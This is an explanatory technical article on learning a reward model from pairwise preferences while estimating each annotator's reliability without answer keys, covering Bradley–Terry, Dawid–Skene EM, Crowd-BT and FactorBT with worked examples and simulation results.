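# Estimating annotator capability and reward together from preference comparisons alone

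## Learning a reward from annotators of unknown skill

A reward model is a function, usually a neural network, that takes an answer or a piece of behaviour and returns a score for how good it is. Developers use one to train an AI system on tasks that people can judge but cannot easily specify as rules, such as answering a question helpfully or making a simulated robot do a backflip. An annotator compares two options at a time and picks the better one, and after some thousands of picks a fitting procedure finds the scores that best account for them. Developers then train the system to favour options that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), although the annotator can also be another model.

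Annotators differ in how well they judge which of two answers is better. Some know the subject and read both answers closely, some are tired and guess, and some have misread the instructions and pick the worse answer every time. An annotator's capability is how well their choices track the reward that the developer wants to learn. Often the developer has no record of capability, only of who chose what. A family of statistical methods is designed to estimate both the reward and each annotator's capability from those choices alone. These methods all build on a formula that has no term for the annotator.

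### From picks to scores

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that the approach works with deep neural networks. Their contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and said which clip was better. About an hour of this was enough to teach the backflip. To turn picks into scores they used the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. If option A has reward $r_A$ and option B has reward $r_B$, the chance that an annotator prefers A is

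$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r_A - r_B,$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function and $\Delta$ is the reward gap. Take two answers with rewards 3 and 1. The gap is 2, so the better answer wins with probability $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or about 0.88. With a gap of 0 the choice is a coin flip, and with a gap of 4 the better answer wins 98% of the time. Rewards of 103 and 101 would also give 0.88, so comparisons can only ever fix differences in reward. Christiano and colleagues liken this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings predicts who wins.

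Fitting runs the formula backwards. Maximum likelihood means choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable, and for comparisons that comes to maximising

$$\ell(r) = \sum_i \log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}_i) - r(\text{rejected}_i)\big).$$

The training loss is this quantity with its sign reversed. If 88 of 100 picks favour the first answer, the best-fitting gap is $\log(88/12)$, which is again about 2. At a gap of 2, each pick for the better answer adds 0.12 to the slope of the log-likelihood, while each pick for the worse answer subtracts 0.88. A surprising label therefore influences the fit about seven times as much as an expected one, and unskilled annotators produce many surprising labels.

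Real datasets don't contain 100 picks on one pair. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that in language-model work an answer is typically compared with only one other answer, and only once. The network can still be fitted because it computes the score from the text, so what it learns from one pair carries over to others. This also lets one annotator's choices provide evidence about another's when the two have never seen the same pair.

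### The missing subscript

The log-likelihood does not depend on who made each choice. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes about 40 contractors who ranked four to nine answers at a time, but its loss takes only the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer as inputs. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in Anthropic's counterpart, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, state that they treat all comparisons as "of equal weight". Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians, point out that this practice assumes every annotator shares the same preference mechanism.

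Sun and colleagues describe what that mechanism would have to be. Each answer has one true reward. Each annotator perceives it with some personal error and picks whichever answer looks better. If the difference between the two errors always follows the standard logistic distribution, the choice probabilities match the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. This assumption requires careful and careless annotators to make errors of the same typical size.

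Now suppose that half of the picks on the two answers above come from annotators who follow the formula and half from annotators who flip coins. The better answer wins about 69% of the time, and the fitted gap is $\log(69/31)$, or 0.8. The order is still right, but the gap is less than half its true size. If the coin-flippers are spread evenly over all comparisons, the effect is mostly to shrink the scale of the rewards. If they cluster on, say, the medical questions, the gaps shrink only there, and the reward model will undervalue good medical answers relative to good answers of other kinds.

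A reward model can fit its data well even when its annotators differ in skill. Bai and colleagues found that the scores of a reward model trained on helpfulness data were very well calibrated, meaning that $\sigma(\Delta)$ matched how often their annotators preferred the higher-scoring answer. But a model fitted to a mixed pool should predict that pool's combined preferences, so the calibration check cannot distinguish 100 middling annotators from 50 excellent ones and 50 who guess.

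### How much annotators disagree

Agreement rates in the early language-model datasets were low enough that annotators could have differed considerably in skill. Bai and colleagues measured about 63% agreement between Anthropic researchers and their annotators on about 320 comparisons, where chance would give 50%. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reported that agreement with the researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient annotators on the hardest pairs of summaries to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest.

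Those are historical figures, from small projects with weaker models, but newer ones are not dramatically higher. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, had professionals compare pieces of work from their own occupations, and the professionals agreed 71% of the time. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a set of legal comparisons built around a scoring rubric, gives around 80% on a double-blind recheck of 5% of its pairs. (Some datasets report Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement. The weighted κ of 0.89 in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) penalises large disagreements more than small ones, and nobody should read it as 89% agreement.)

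Some of this disagreement comes from close calls rather than lack of skill. Two annotators who both follow the Bradley–Terry formula perfectly, with a reward gap of 2, agree with probability $0.88^2 + 0.12^2$, or about 79%. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, even the researchers agreed with one another only about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs, and about 95% of the time when they had discussed the comparisons. People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and picked the same side in 68% of them. The figure was 74% where they had first called one answer "much" better and 59% where they had called it "slightly" better. The sample is tiny, but the result fits the formula's prediction that choices are less stable when the gap is small.

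A useful model of annotators therefore has to separate a hard comparison from a poor judge.

### Two ways to put the annotator in

One way is to add a chance of reporting the wrong thing. Imagine that each comparison first produces a correct preference according to the Bradley–Terry formula, and that annotator $k$ then reports it faithfully with probability $\eta_k$ and reports its reverse otherwise. The chance that annotator $k$ picks A is

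$$P_k(A \text{ over } B) = \eta_k\,\sigma(\Delta) + (1-\eta_k)\,\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big).$$

$\eta_k$ is the annotator's reliability. At 1 the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry, at 0.5 the annotator is guessing, and below 0.5 they tend to report the opposite of the correct preference.

The other way is to multiply the reward gap:

$$P_k(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma(\beta_k \Delta).$$

Here $\beta_k$ is the annotator's sensitivity. A value of 1 gives plain Bradley–Terry, 0 means random guessing, and a negative value means the annotator systematically prefers the worse option. In Sun and colleagues' account of personal errors, sensitivity is one divided by the typical size of the annotator's error. Liu and colleagues list several studies that use this multiplier, often under the name "rationality". *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) is a recent example of learning the multiplier and the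 reward together.

Low reliability and low sensitivity can produce the same accuracy on a single pair. With a gap of 2, an annotator with reliability 0.8 picks the better answer 73% of the time, and so does an annotator with sensitivity 0.5. At a gap of 6, where the comparison is easier, the annotator with sensitivity 0.5 is right 95% of the time, while the one with reliability 0.8 is right 80% of the time and would stay at that level however large the gap became. Reliability therefore suits slips, misread instructions and inattention, and sensitivity suits people who miss fine distinctions but can see large ones. Most annotators presumably make both kinds of error. A single number per person is also crude because, as Liu and colleagues note, the same annotator may be dependable on some kinds of prompt and poor on others.

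Christiano and colleagues already allowed for unreliable annotators in 2017. They assumed a 10% chance that a response was uniformly random, because people keep making some errors even when the reward gap is extreme. A random response is right half the time, so this amounts to a reliability of 0.95, fixed in advance and the same for every annotator.

### Why not just test the annotators?

If a developer already knew each $\eta_k$ or $\beta_k$, fitting the reward would require only a small change to the usual procedure. An external capability label is any evidence of an annotator's skill from outside the comparisons, such as performance on test questions with known answers, credentials, or a track record.

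Developers do check annotators' work in practice. The InstructGPT team screened candidate annotators partly by how often their rankings matched the researchers', with a soft cutoff at 75%. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* describes paying annotators during a training phase, requiring a minimum level of agreement with the researchers, drawing 10–20% of each annotator's questions from a shared pool, and dismissing the lowest performers. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the vendor, Scale AI, mixed benchmark items into the real work and kept a running estimate of each annotator's performance. The paper adds that the total cost of human labeling was somewhat higher than its label counts suggest, because the quality-control answers and the work of rejected annotators were not used in the experiments.

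That overhead is manageable for short texts. In *GDPval*, however, a single comparison took over an hour on average, so each test question takes about an hour of a professional's time, plus the work of establishing the right answer. Bai and colleagues skipped label checks. They spot-checked their annotators' writing instead, on the conjecture that good writers would be good judges, and measured agreement only afterwards, which produced the 63% figure.

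A bigger problem than cost is that a test needs an answer key, which has to come from someone who judges better than the people taking the test. For the summaries, the researchers' choices served as the key, but the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 points), no more than the annotators agreed with them (77%, ±2 points). The professionals in *GDPval* had 14 years of experience on average and had passed a video interview, a background check and a quiz to join the project. When two of them disagree about work in their own field, as they do in 29% of cases, there is no obvious third person to ask, and credentials can't settle the question because both have them.

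It is also uncertain how much the outside measures help. The InstructGPT project hired a second group from the same vendors without any screening, and its members agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, more than the screened group did. (Agreement within a group is not accuracy, so this may mean little.) *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that leaving out annotators with poor agreement rates did not improve the reward model. Giving mediocre annotators less weight might work better than excluding them, since their labels still carry some information, but the result suggests that better knowledge of who is skilled may not produce a better reward.

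### A circle, and a way to work inside it

Without an answer key, the definitions are circular, because good annotators are those whose choices agree with the reward, and the reward is whatever good annotators agree on.

This circularity is easy to miss. *HelpSteer2* (2024), a dataset of rated answers, had up to five annotators score each answer and kept the three who agreed most. Along with other quality measures, this raised the weighted κ for helpfulness from 0.465 to 0.706. Part of that rise is automatic, because dropping dissenters raises agreement even when they were the only annotators paying attention.

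The comparisons can still help break this circularity, because some pairings of a reward with a set of skills explain them better than others. Suppose that annotators 1 and 2 pick the same option in 90 of 100 comparisons, and that annotator 3 matches each of them about half the time. Perhaps 1 and 2 are skilled and 3 is guessing, or perhaps 3 is skilled and the other two are guessing. Maximum likelihood estimation selects the first explanation, because two people guessing independently would match about 50 times, and 90 matches would be extremely unlikely. This reasoning assumes that annotators who are not skilled choose independently, but two who share a misconception could also match 90 times. The picks are also explained equally well if 1 and 2 are both reliably wrong and the true reward is the reverse of the one their picks suggest.

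To apply this reasoning to a large dataset, statisticians introduce latent variables, which are unobserved quantities in the model. In the reliability model, the latent variable for each comparison is whether the annotator's label is the correct preference or its reverse. If a developer knew which labels were wrong, they could easily reverse them, fit the reward in the usual way, and count each annotator's errors. Conversely, if they knew the reward and the reliabilities, they could easily calculate how likely each label was to be correct.

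Expectation-maximisation (EM) alternates between those two easy problems. It starts from a rough guess, for instance that everyone is fairly reliable, and fits a reward. It then uses that reward and the current reliabilities to compute the probability that each label is correct. Next, it refits the reward, weighting each label according to that probability, and sets each annotator's reliability to the average probability over their labels. If an annotator keeps contradicting large reward gaps, their reliability falls, their labels count for less, and the reward shifts a little towards everyone else's choices. These steps repeat until the estimates stop changing. The equations come with the Dawid–Skene model, which applied the idea to error rates long before reward models existed. The sensitivity model has no hidden variable for whether a label is correct, but a similar alternation works there,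 improving the reward with the sensitivities held fixed and then the sensitivities with the reward held fixed.

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) give some evidence, without modelling annotators, that a fitted reward can be used to check the labels it was fitted to. They trained ten reward models on Anthropic's public comparisons and, for each pair, averaged the models' reward gaps between the preferred and rejected responses. The average was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs, meaning that the models on average scored the rejected response higher despite having been trained on the opposite label. Wang and colleagues then ran the same check on held-out pairs and had GPT-4 label them afresh. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 96% of the 500 pairs with the highest average gap and on 16% of the 500 with the lowest. GPT-4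 is also fallible and may share some of the reward models' preferences, but a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

Identifying unreliable annotators from suspect labels is harder when each label is a choice between only two options. *REALM* (2026) describes a method that learns one expertise value per annotator while fine-tuning a language model, without access to correct answers. In its experiments on ordinary labelled questions, the estimates always ranked the annotators correctly. On the four datasets with more than two possible labels, annotators whose true value was 0.9 received estimates between 0.81 and 0.99. The one remaining dataset had two possible labels, as every comparison without ties does, and there even the reliable annotator's estimate was 0.28.

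## Estimating error rates without right answers: Dawid–Skene and Crowd-BT

A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* in 1979. In their problem, several observers sort the same cases into categories, and nobody knows the right answers. For example, several doctors might judge whether the same patients are fit for surgery. The Dawid–Skene model uses only the observers' labels to estimate the right category of every case and the error rates of every observer. It doesn't involve rewards, but later methods for comparisons reuse most of its approach.

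### Confusion matrices and the two steps

The model describes each annotator $k$ by a confusion matrix, a table of probabilities $\theta^{(k)}_{c\ell}$ that the annotator reports category $\ell$ when the right category is $c$. A doctor who catches almost every unfit patient but also turns away many fit ones has a low error rate in the "unfit" row and a high one in the "fit" row. The parameters $\pi_c$ give the share of cases in each category. The model assumes that annotators make errors independently of one another, given the right category.

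EM then alternates between two calculations. The E-step holds the error rates fixed and computes the probability that case $i$ belongs to category $c$, given the labels $\ell_{ik}$ that it received:

$$p_i(c) = \frac{\pi_c \prod_k \theta^{(k)}_{c,\ell_{ik}}}{\sum_{c'} \pi_{c'} \prod_k \theta^{(k)}_{c',\ell_{ik}}}.$$

The M-step holds those probabilities fixed and re-estimates everything else:

$$\pi_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i(c), \qquad \theta^{(k)}_{c\ell} = \frac{\sum_{i:\,\ell_{ik}=\ell}\, p_i(c)}{\sum_i p_i(c)},$$

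where the sums for annotator $k$ run over the cases that $k$ labelled. This is ordinary counting, except with fractions. A patient who is 80% likely to be unfit counts as 0.8 of an unfit patient and 0.2 of a fit one.

For a comparison, the two categories are "the first option is better" and "the second option is better". If an annotator is equally accurate in both cases, the second row of the matrix is the first in reverse, so one number, the reliability $\eta_k$, determines the whole matrix. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026), which estimates the reliability of several language models answering the same questions, makes a similar simplification for questions with many possible answers. It assumes each model's errors are spread evenly over the wrong answers, because the number of parameters in a full matrix grows with the square of the number of possible answers.

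Here is one E-step with numbers. An annotator with reliability 0.9 picks answer A, and two annotators with reliability 0.6 pick answer B. Before seeing the labels, A and B are equally likely to be better. If A is better, the first annotator is right and the other two are wrong, which has probability $0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.144$. If B is better, the probability is $0.1 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.036$. So A is the better answer with probability

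$$\frac{0.144}{0.144 + 0.036} = 0.8,$$

although the majority chose B. In the M-step, this comparison adds 0.8 of a correct label to the first annotator's total and 0.2 to each of the others.

At the start, the algorithm doesn't know which annotator has an accuracy of 0.9. If everyone begins at 0.6, the same three labels give A a probability of only 0.4, which lowers the lone dissenter's estimated accuracy. Other comparisons can correct this. If the other two annotators often contradict each other elsewhere, while the dissenter usually sides with the majority, the dissenter's estimate rises above theirs over successive rounds, and the verdict on this comparison eventually switches to A.

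### Votes in log-odds

Taking logarithms turns the products in the E-step into a weighted vote. With an even prior and two options,

$$\log\frac{P(\text{A better})}{P(\text{B better})} = \sum_{k \text{ chose A}} \log\frac{\eta_k}{1-\eta_k} \;-\; \sum_{k \text{ chose B}} \log\frac{\eta_k}{1-\eta_k}.$$

An annotator with reliability 0.9 has a weight of 2.20, and one with reliability 0.6 has a weight of 0.41. In the example, the total is $2.20 - 0.41 - 0.41$, or about 1.39, which is the logarithm of 4 and gives the probability of 0.8. It would take six annotators at 0.6 to outvote one at 0.9. A guesser has a weight of zero, and an annotator with reliability 0.1 has a weight of −2.20, so their pick for B counts as a strong vote for A.

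EM can beat a majority vote only when its weights change some of the verdicts. With the three annotators above, the weighted vote always follows the best annotator and is right 90% of the time, while the majority is right 79% of the time. But with reliabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, the two weaker annotators have a combined weight of 1.69, against 1.39 for the best, so the weighted vote always matches the majority. Estimating the weights would then gain nothing, and errors in the estimates could do some harm. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), a guide to labelling research data with language models, accordingly recommends Dawid–Skene where several annotators label the same items and have different error patterns.

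In EM, the weight $\log(\eta/(1-\eta))$ has no upper limit, so an annotator whose estimated $\eta$ reaches 1 overrules everybody else. An annotator with ten labels can easily reach 1 by luck. One remedy is a Beta prior, which acts like a few imaginary labels added to each annotator's record. With four imaginary correct labels and one imaginary error, ten out of ten becomes 14 out of 15, or 0.93. *E³mo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of emotion understanding, puts such a prior on each human annotator's reliability to keep estimates based on few labels from reaching 0 or 1. It also cautions that the fitted reliability is a model estimate, not an independent measurement of accuracy.

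EM can also stop at a local maximum, a solution that no small change improves although a better one exists elsewhere. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* proves that its reliabilities are identifiable under stated conditions, but still warns of this problem. Identifiability means that the data determine the reliabilities, but EM may still fail to find them.

Some uses of Dawid–Skene rely on outside answers. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) uses it to combine labels from two language-model classifiers, but sets the starting error rates from 400 human annotations that it treats as correct. Such help is hard to avoid with only two annotators, because different reliabilities can produce the same agreement rate. For example, two annotators with reliability 0.9 agree 82% of the time, and so do a perfect annotator and one with reliability 0.82.

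### Difficulty, and a classifier in the loop

Dawid–Skene assumes an annotator has the same error rates on obvious and borderline cases. In 2009 Whitehill and colleagues relaxed this assumption with GLAD (Generative Model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties). If annotator $k$ has ability $a_k$ and case $i$ has ease $d_i$, the chance of a correct label is $\sigma(a_k d_i)$. An annotator with ability 2 is right 88% of the time on a case with ease 1 and 55% of the time on a case with ease 0.1. EM estimates the abilities, the eases and the correct labels together. The formula is nearly the same as the sensitivity model $\sigma(\beta_k\Delta)$, but GLAD has to estimate each case's ease separately, while the sensitivity model gets it from the reward gap. GLAD therefore needs several labels on each case, which preference datasets for language models rarely have.

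In 2010, Raykar and colleagues dealt with sparse labels by training a classifier within the EM algorithm. *Optimizing Resources for On-the-Fly Label Estimation with Multiple Unknown Medical Experts* (2025) describes their algorithm as jointly estimating the true labels, the annotators' reliabilities and the classifier's weights. In a small change to the E-step, the classifier uses each case's features to give it its own prior, which replaces the shared prior $\pi_c$. The M-step then retrains the classifier on the updated probabilities. The estimate for a case with only one label therefore also uses what the classifier has learned from similar cases.

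Gupta and Narayanan (2018), in *Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators*, apply this to comparisons. Each item's score is a linear function of its features, and the logistic function of the difference between two scores gives the prior probability that the first item is better. Each annotator flips the correct preference with a fixed probability, $1-\eta_k$ in the notation used here. Suppose the scores give A a 0.88 probability of being better, and an annotator with reliability 0.6 picks B. The weights are $0.88 \times 0.4 = 0.352$ for A being better and $0.12 \times 0.6 = 0.072$ for B, so A is still better with probability 0.83. If the annotator's reliability were 0.95, the same label would lower that probability to 0.28. This is close to a method for training a reward model, except that the scoring function is linear rather than a neural network.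 However, Gupta and Narayanan initialize both the scoring function and the flip probabilities at random, so nothing in the algorithm favours the right ranking over its exact reverse.

### Crowd-BT

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, used the reliability model to rank items from crowdsourced comparisons, under the name Crowd-BT:

$$P_k(A \text{ over } B) = \eta_k\,\sigma(\Delta) + (1-\eta_k)\,\sigma(-\Delta).$$

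Chen and colleagues wanted to distinguish annotators who answer at random from those who give reversed answers, either out of malice or because they misread the instructions. In Crowd-BT, a random annotator's labels have no effect on the scores, while each label from an annotator with $\eta_k = 0$ counts as a perfect annotator's label for the other option. Chen and colleagues objected that an earlier model by Volkovs and Zemel, which gave each annotator their own noise level, could not distinguish these two kinds of annotator.

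Crowd-BT shares Dawid–Skene's vocabulary but makes a different assumption about what annotators report. In Dawid–Skene, and in Gupta and Narayanan's model, each pair has one correct preference that every annotator reports on, so two annotators with reliability 1 always agree. Crowd-BT's likelihood draws a new preference from the Bradley–Terry formula for each label, so even two annotators with reliability 1 sometimes disagree, and disagreements on close calls count less against an annotator's estimated reliability. If each pair gets just one label, the two assumptions give identical predictions.

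Reliability also changes how far a single label can move the scores. Chen and colleagues derive an online version of Crowd-BT that updates after each label, and in it the chosen item's score rises in proportion to $w - \sigma(\Delta)$. Here $\Delta$ is the chosen item's score minus the rejected item's, and $w$ is the posterior weight, the probability that the label is correct:

$$w = \frac{\eta_k\,\sigma(\Delta)}{\eta_k\,\sigma(\Delta) + (1-\eta_k)\,\sigma(-\Delta)}.$$

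With $\eta_k = 1$ the weight is always 1 and this is plain Bradley–Terry, where a label that contradicts a gap of 2 has a pull of 0.88. With $\eta_k = 0.9$ that pull falls to 0.43. The pull of a label that contradicts a gap of 6 falls from nearly 1 to 0.02, because such a label is far more likely to be a slip than a real preference. The pull of a label that agrees with a gap of 2 barely changes, from 0.12 to 0.10. Even a good annotator's most surprising labels therefore lose most of their influence, which helps if they are slips but hurts if the current scores are wrong.

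#### Fitting the scores and reliabilities

The standard version uses the whole dataset at once and alternates between two steps. It finds the best scores with the reliabilities held fixed, using L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser. It then finds the best reliabilities between 0 and 1 with the scores held fixed, using a form of Newton's method. This increases the same likelihood as EM would, but it isn't EM because it never computes the probability that each label is correct. The likelihood has more than one peak, so the result can depend on the starting point. Chen and colleagues suggest starting every annotator at $\eta_k = 1$ and optimising the scores first, so that the first step is an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit.

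Even when all annotators are perfect, the likelihood can have no maximum. Suppose A and B have each beaten the other once, C and D have each beaten the other once, A has beaten C, B has beaten D, and neither C nor D has ever beaten A or B. Raising the scores of A and B and lowering those of C and D by the same amount always makes the data more probable, so no finite scores fit best. A finite best fit requires a chain of wins from every item to every other. Sparse data often fail this condition, because a single undefeated item is enough to violate it.

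Crowd-BT's solution is a virtual item with a fixed score $s_0$. An imaginary perfect annotator compares it with every real item, and each real item records one win and one loss. This adds

$$\lambda \sum_i \big[\log \sigma(s_0 - s_i) + \log \sigma(s_i - s_0)\big]$$

to the log-likelihood, where $s_i$ is the score of item $i$ and $\lambda$ sets how much the imaginary comparisons count. Each term is largest when $s_i = s_0$, so the penalty pulls scores together. Take two items, with one perfectly reliable label between them. Without the penalty the best-fitting gap is infinite. With $\lambda = 0.1$ it is about 2.8, and with $\lambda = 1$ it is about 1.1. Fixing $s_0$ also settles the additive constant that comparisons leave open.

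*Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer, 2025) uses EM to fit almost the same model as Crowd-BT. It assumes that an annotator judges by the Bradley–Terry formula with probability $q_k$ and flips a coin otherwise, which gives a preference probability of $q_k\sigma(\Delta) + (1-q_k)/2$. Setting $\eta_k = (1+q_k)/2$ turns this into Crowd-BT, except that $\eta_k$ can't drop below 0.5. The method can therefore ignore a reversed annotator but can't use their labels. But both EM steps have closed-form solutions, and each round improves the fit until it converges.

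Aczel and colleagues criticise Crowd-BT for relying on gradient-based fitting with no guarantee of convergence. This seems overstated for the 2013 procedure, because alternating between two exact maximisations can't make the fit worse either, and both methods can end at a local maximum. They also say Crowd-BT places Gaussian priors on the annotators' parameters, but the 2013 paper uses Beta priors, and only in the online version. Their Crowd-BT baseline is a later implementation by Google Research.

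### Does Crowd-BT need test questions?

Crowd-BT belongs among the label-free methods because, according to its original paper, it does not normally need comparisons with known answers. The paper recommends starting every annotator's reliability at 1 as long as annotators are on average better than random, and it used that start in its own test on real data. It suggests measuring each annotator on a handful of pairs with known answers only when random and reversed annotators dominate, which it considers rare. The paper therefore does not support the statement in *Finding the Signal in the Spam* that Crowd-BT requires a gold-standard dataset of such comparisons to initialise the reliabilities.

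Chen and colleagues compared the two starts in a simulation in their 2013 paper. They created 100 items with known scores and 100 annotators, drew 400 pairs, and had ten annotators label each pair. They varied the annotators' average reliability and measured accuracy as the share of all item pairs that the fitted scores ordered correctly.

| Average reliability | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
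|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 0.882 | 0.890 | 0.800 | 0.542 | 0.171 | 0.144 |
| Crowd-BT, everyone starts at 1 | 0.899 | 0.918 | 0.869 | 0.849 | 0.109 | 0.122 |
| Crowd-BT, start from five test pairs | 0.899 | 0.917 | 0.869 | 0.850 | 0.897 | 0.878 |

While the average is 0.5 or higher, the test pairs make no difference. At 0.33, they raise accuracy from 0.109 to 0.897. An accuracy of 0.109 means that 89% of the pairs are in the wrong order, so without test pairs Crowd-BT had recovered almost the whole ranking in reverse. The five test pairs showed which end of the ranking was the top, but they gave very little information about individual annotators, because five answers can't distinguish an accuracy of 0.6 from one of 0.8.

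In the 0.50 column, Crowd-BT reaches 0.849, while plain Bradley–Terry is little better than chance. The annotators there ranged widely, with about half above 0.5 and half below, so a method that can reverse bad labels had plenty of information to use. However, the first Bradley–Terry fit happened to be slightly better than chance, at 0.542. If it had been 0.46, the later rounds would probably have amplified the wrong direction just as effectively.

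Other methods avoid test questions by building the same assumption, that most annotators are better than chance, into their starting values or priors. *E³mo-Bench* starts every reliability at 0.5, where a label has no effect on the scores, and uses a prior that favours fairly reliable annotators. The GitHub study's error-rate priors also favour accurate annotators. This assumption still comes from outside the comparisons, but it is much weaker than knowing a score for each person, and it is usually reasonable.

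Chen and colleagues mention building test pairs without an expert by taking pairs that more than ten annotators have compared and on which at least 90% agree. These pairs can help rank annotators against one another, but they can't establish which direction is correct, because if most annotators reverse the true order, the near-unanimous pairs will be reversed too.

### What the estimates gained

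A second simulation compared ways of distributing 4,000 labels across pairs, using annotators with an average reliability of 0.67. With $\lambda = 0.1$, Crowd-BT had an accuracy of 0.955 with one label on each of 4,000 pairs, 0.893 with ten labels on each of 400 pairs, and 0.793 with twenty labels on each of 200 pairs. Plain Bradley–Terry had accuracies of 0.849, 0.803 and 0.745. Repeating labels on the same pair made almost no difference to how well Crowd-BT judged annotators. The correlation between estimated and true reliability was 0.956 with single labels and 0.957 with ten.

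This is encouraging for preference datasets, where most pairs get one label, but the simulation had only 100 items. Each item appeared in about 80 comparisons, so the annotators' work overlapped through shared items even when they never labelled the same pair. Crowd-BT gives every item its own free score, so if a language model's answer appears in only one comparison, the other comparisons provide no check on that label. A reward model that scores the text can restore the overlap, to the extent that it generalises correctly.

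The test on real data was harder. On the crowdsourcing platform CrowdFlower, 624 people in the United States and Canada judged which of two text passages was more difficult to read. They made 12,728 comparisons, at most 40 per person, among 491 documents with known reading levels from 1 to 12. At the best setting of $\lambda$, accuracy was 0.698 for Crowd-BT, 0.686 for the Volkovs–Zemel noise model, 0.682 for plain Bradley–Terry, and 0.670 for taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting. Majority voting presumably did worst because it treats a 3–2 split like a unanimous verdict. Crowd-BT beat the others at every value of $\lambda$ tested, but its gain over ignoring the annotators altogether was less than two percentage points. Chen and colleagues knew that the annotators on this task were fairly good, so there was less to correct than in the simulations.

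The fit rated about half of the annotators as perfect. They had contributed about 20 comparisons each on average, so these ratings are probably due more to using maximum likelihood with few labels than to the annotators' skill.

*Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the same reading data and found a similarly small gain from Crowd-BT. Measured by Kendall's τ, the share of item pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, Crowd-BT scored 0.354 and plain Bradley–Terry 0.340. If there were no ties, that would be 67.7% of pairs in the right order against 67.0%. Replacing the logistic curve in both models with a normal one removed almost all of the difference (0.339 against 0.338). Three versions of the sensitivity model scored higher, at 0.368 to 0.375, so on this dataset the choice of annotator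 model made at least as much difference as whether one was used.

Reliability estimates seem to have helped more in deciding whom to ask. The online version of Crowd-BT can choose the next pair and annotator together, picking the combination with the highest expected information. Part of that information comes from testing annotators on pairs whose estimated order is already nearly certain. A setting controls how much weight learning about annotators gets relative to learning about items. To reach 98% of the best accuracy on the reading data, random selection took 7,250 comparisons. Active selection took 1,850 with no weight on learning about annotators, 1,400 with a moderate weight, and 3,650 with a heavy weight, which spent too many questions on testing annotators. Most of the saving therefore came from choosing informative comparisons, and a smaller part from testing annotators.

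### Annotators who click one side

Some annotators are swayed by things that have nothing to do with quality, such as which option is on the left. Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators*, looked for such annotators in several crowdsourced datasets. In one, where the task was to judge people's ages, they flagged 17 annotators. One had clicked left all 63 times, and another had clicked right all 30 times. These are easy to catch by eye, but others had mixed records, such as 90 clicks on the left and 270 on the right. A record like that could come from somebody who judges the clear cases and clicks a favourite side when tired or unsure. Xu and colleagues model this bias by adding a constant for each annotator to the score gap, which shifts their choices towards one side.

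Crowd-BT cannot represent an annotator's preference for one side. If the options appear in random order, someone who always clicks left is correct half the time, and their estimated reliability should settle near 0.5. That is appropriate for them, but a single reliability score gives too little weight to the good judgments of someone who only sometimes clicks left regardless of quality. A full Dawid–Skene confusion matrix could represent the bias as high accuracy when the left option is better and low accuracy when the right option is better.

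FactorBT, which Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, developed at the search company Yandex, handles position and any other recorded feature of the task's layout. With probability $m_k$ the annotator judges on merit, and otherwise they react to the layout:

$$P_k(A \text{ over } B) = m_k\,\sigma(\Delta) + (1-m_k)\,\sigma(b_k \cdot x).$$

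Each entry of the vector $x$ records an irrelevant feature, with 1 if only A has the feature, −1 if only B has it and 0 otherwise. The vector $b_k$ holds annotator $k$'s reaction to each feature. All the parameters can be fitted by gradient methods, without EM-style latent variables, and Crowd-BT's virtual item keeps the scores finite. If $b_k$ is zero, the second term is a coin flip and the formula becomes Aczel and colleagues' model, or Crowd-BT with $\eta_k = (1+m_k)/2$.

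If an annotator judges on merit 70% of the time and otherwise clicks left with probability 0.95, Crowd-BT would estimate a reliability of about 0.85 and treat all of the annotator's picks alike. FactorBT treats the right-hand picks as more trustworthy. When two options have equal rewards, a right-hand pick came from a judgment on merit with probability 0.96, compared with 0.55 for a left-hand pick.

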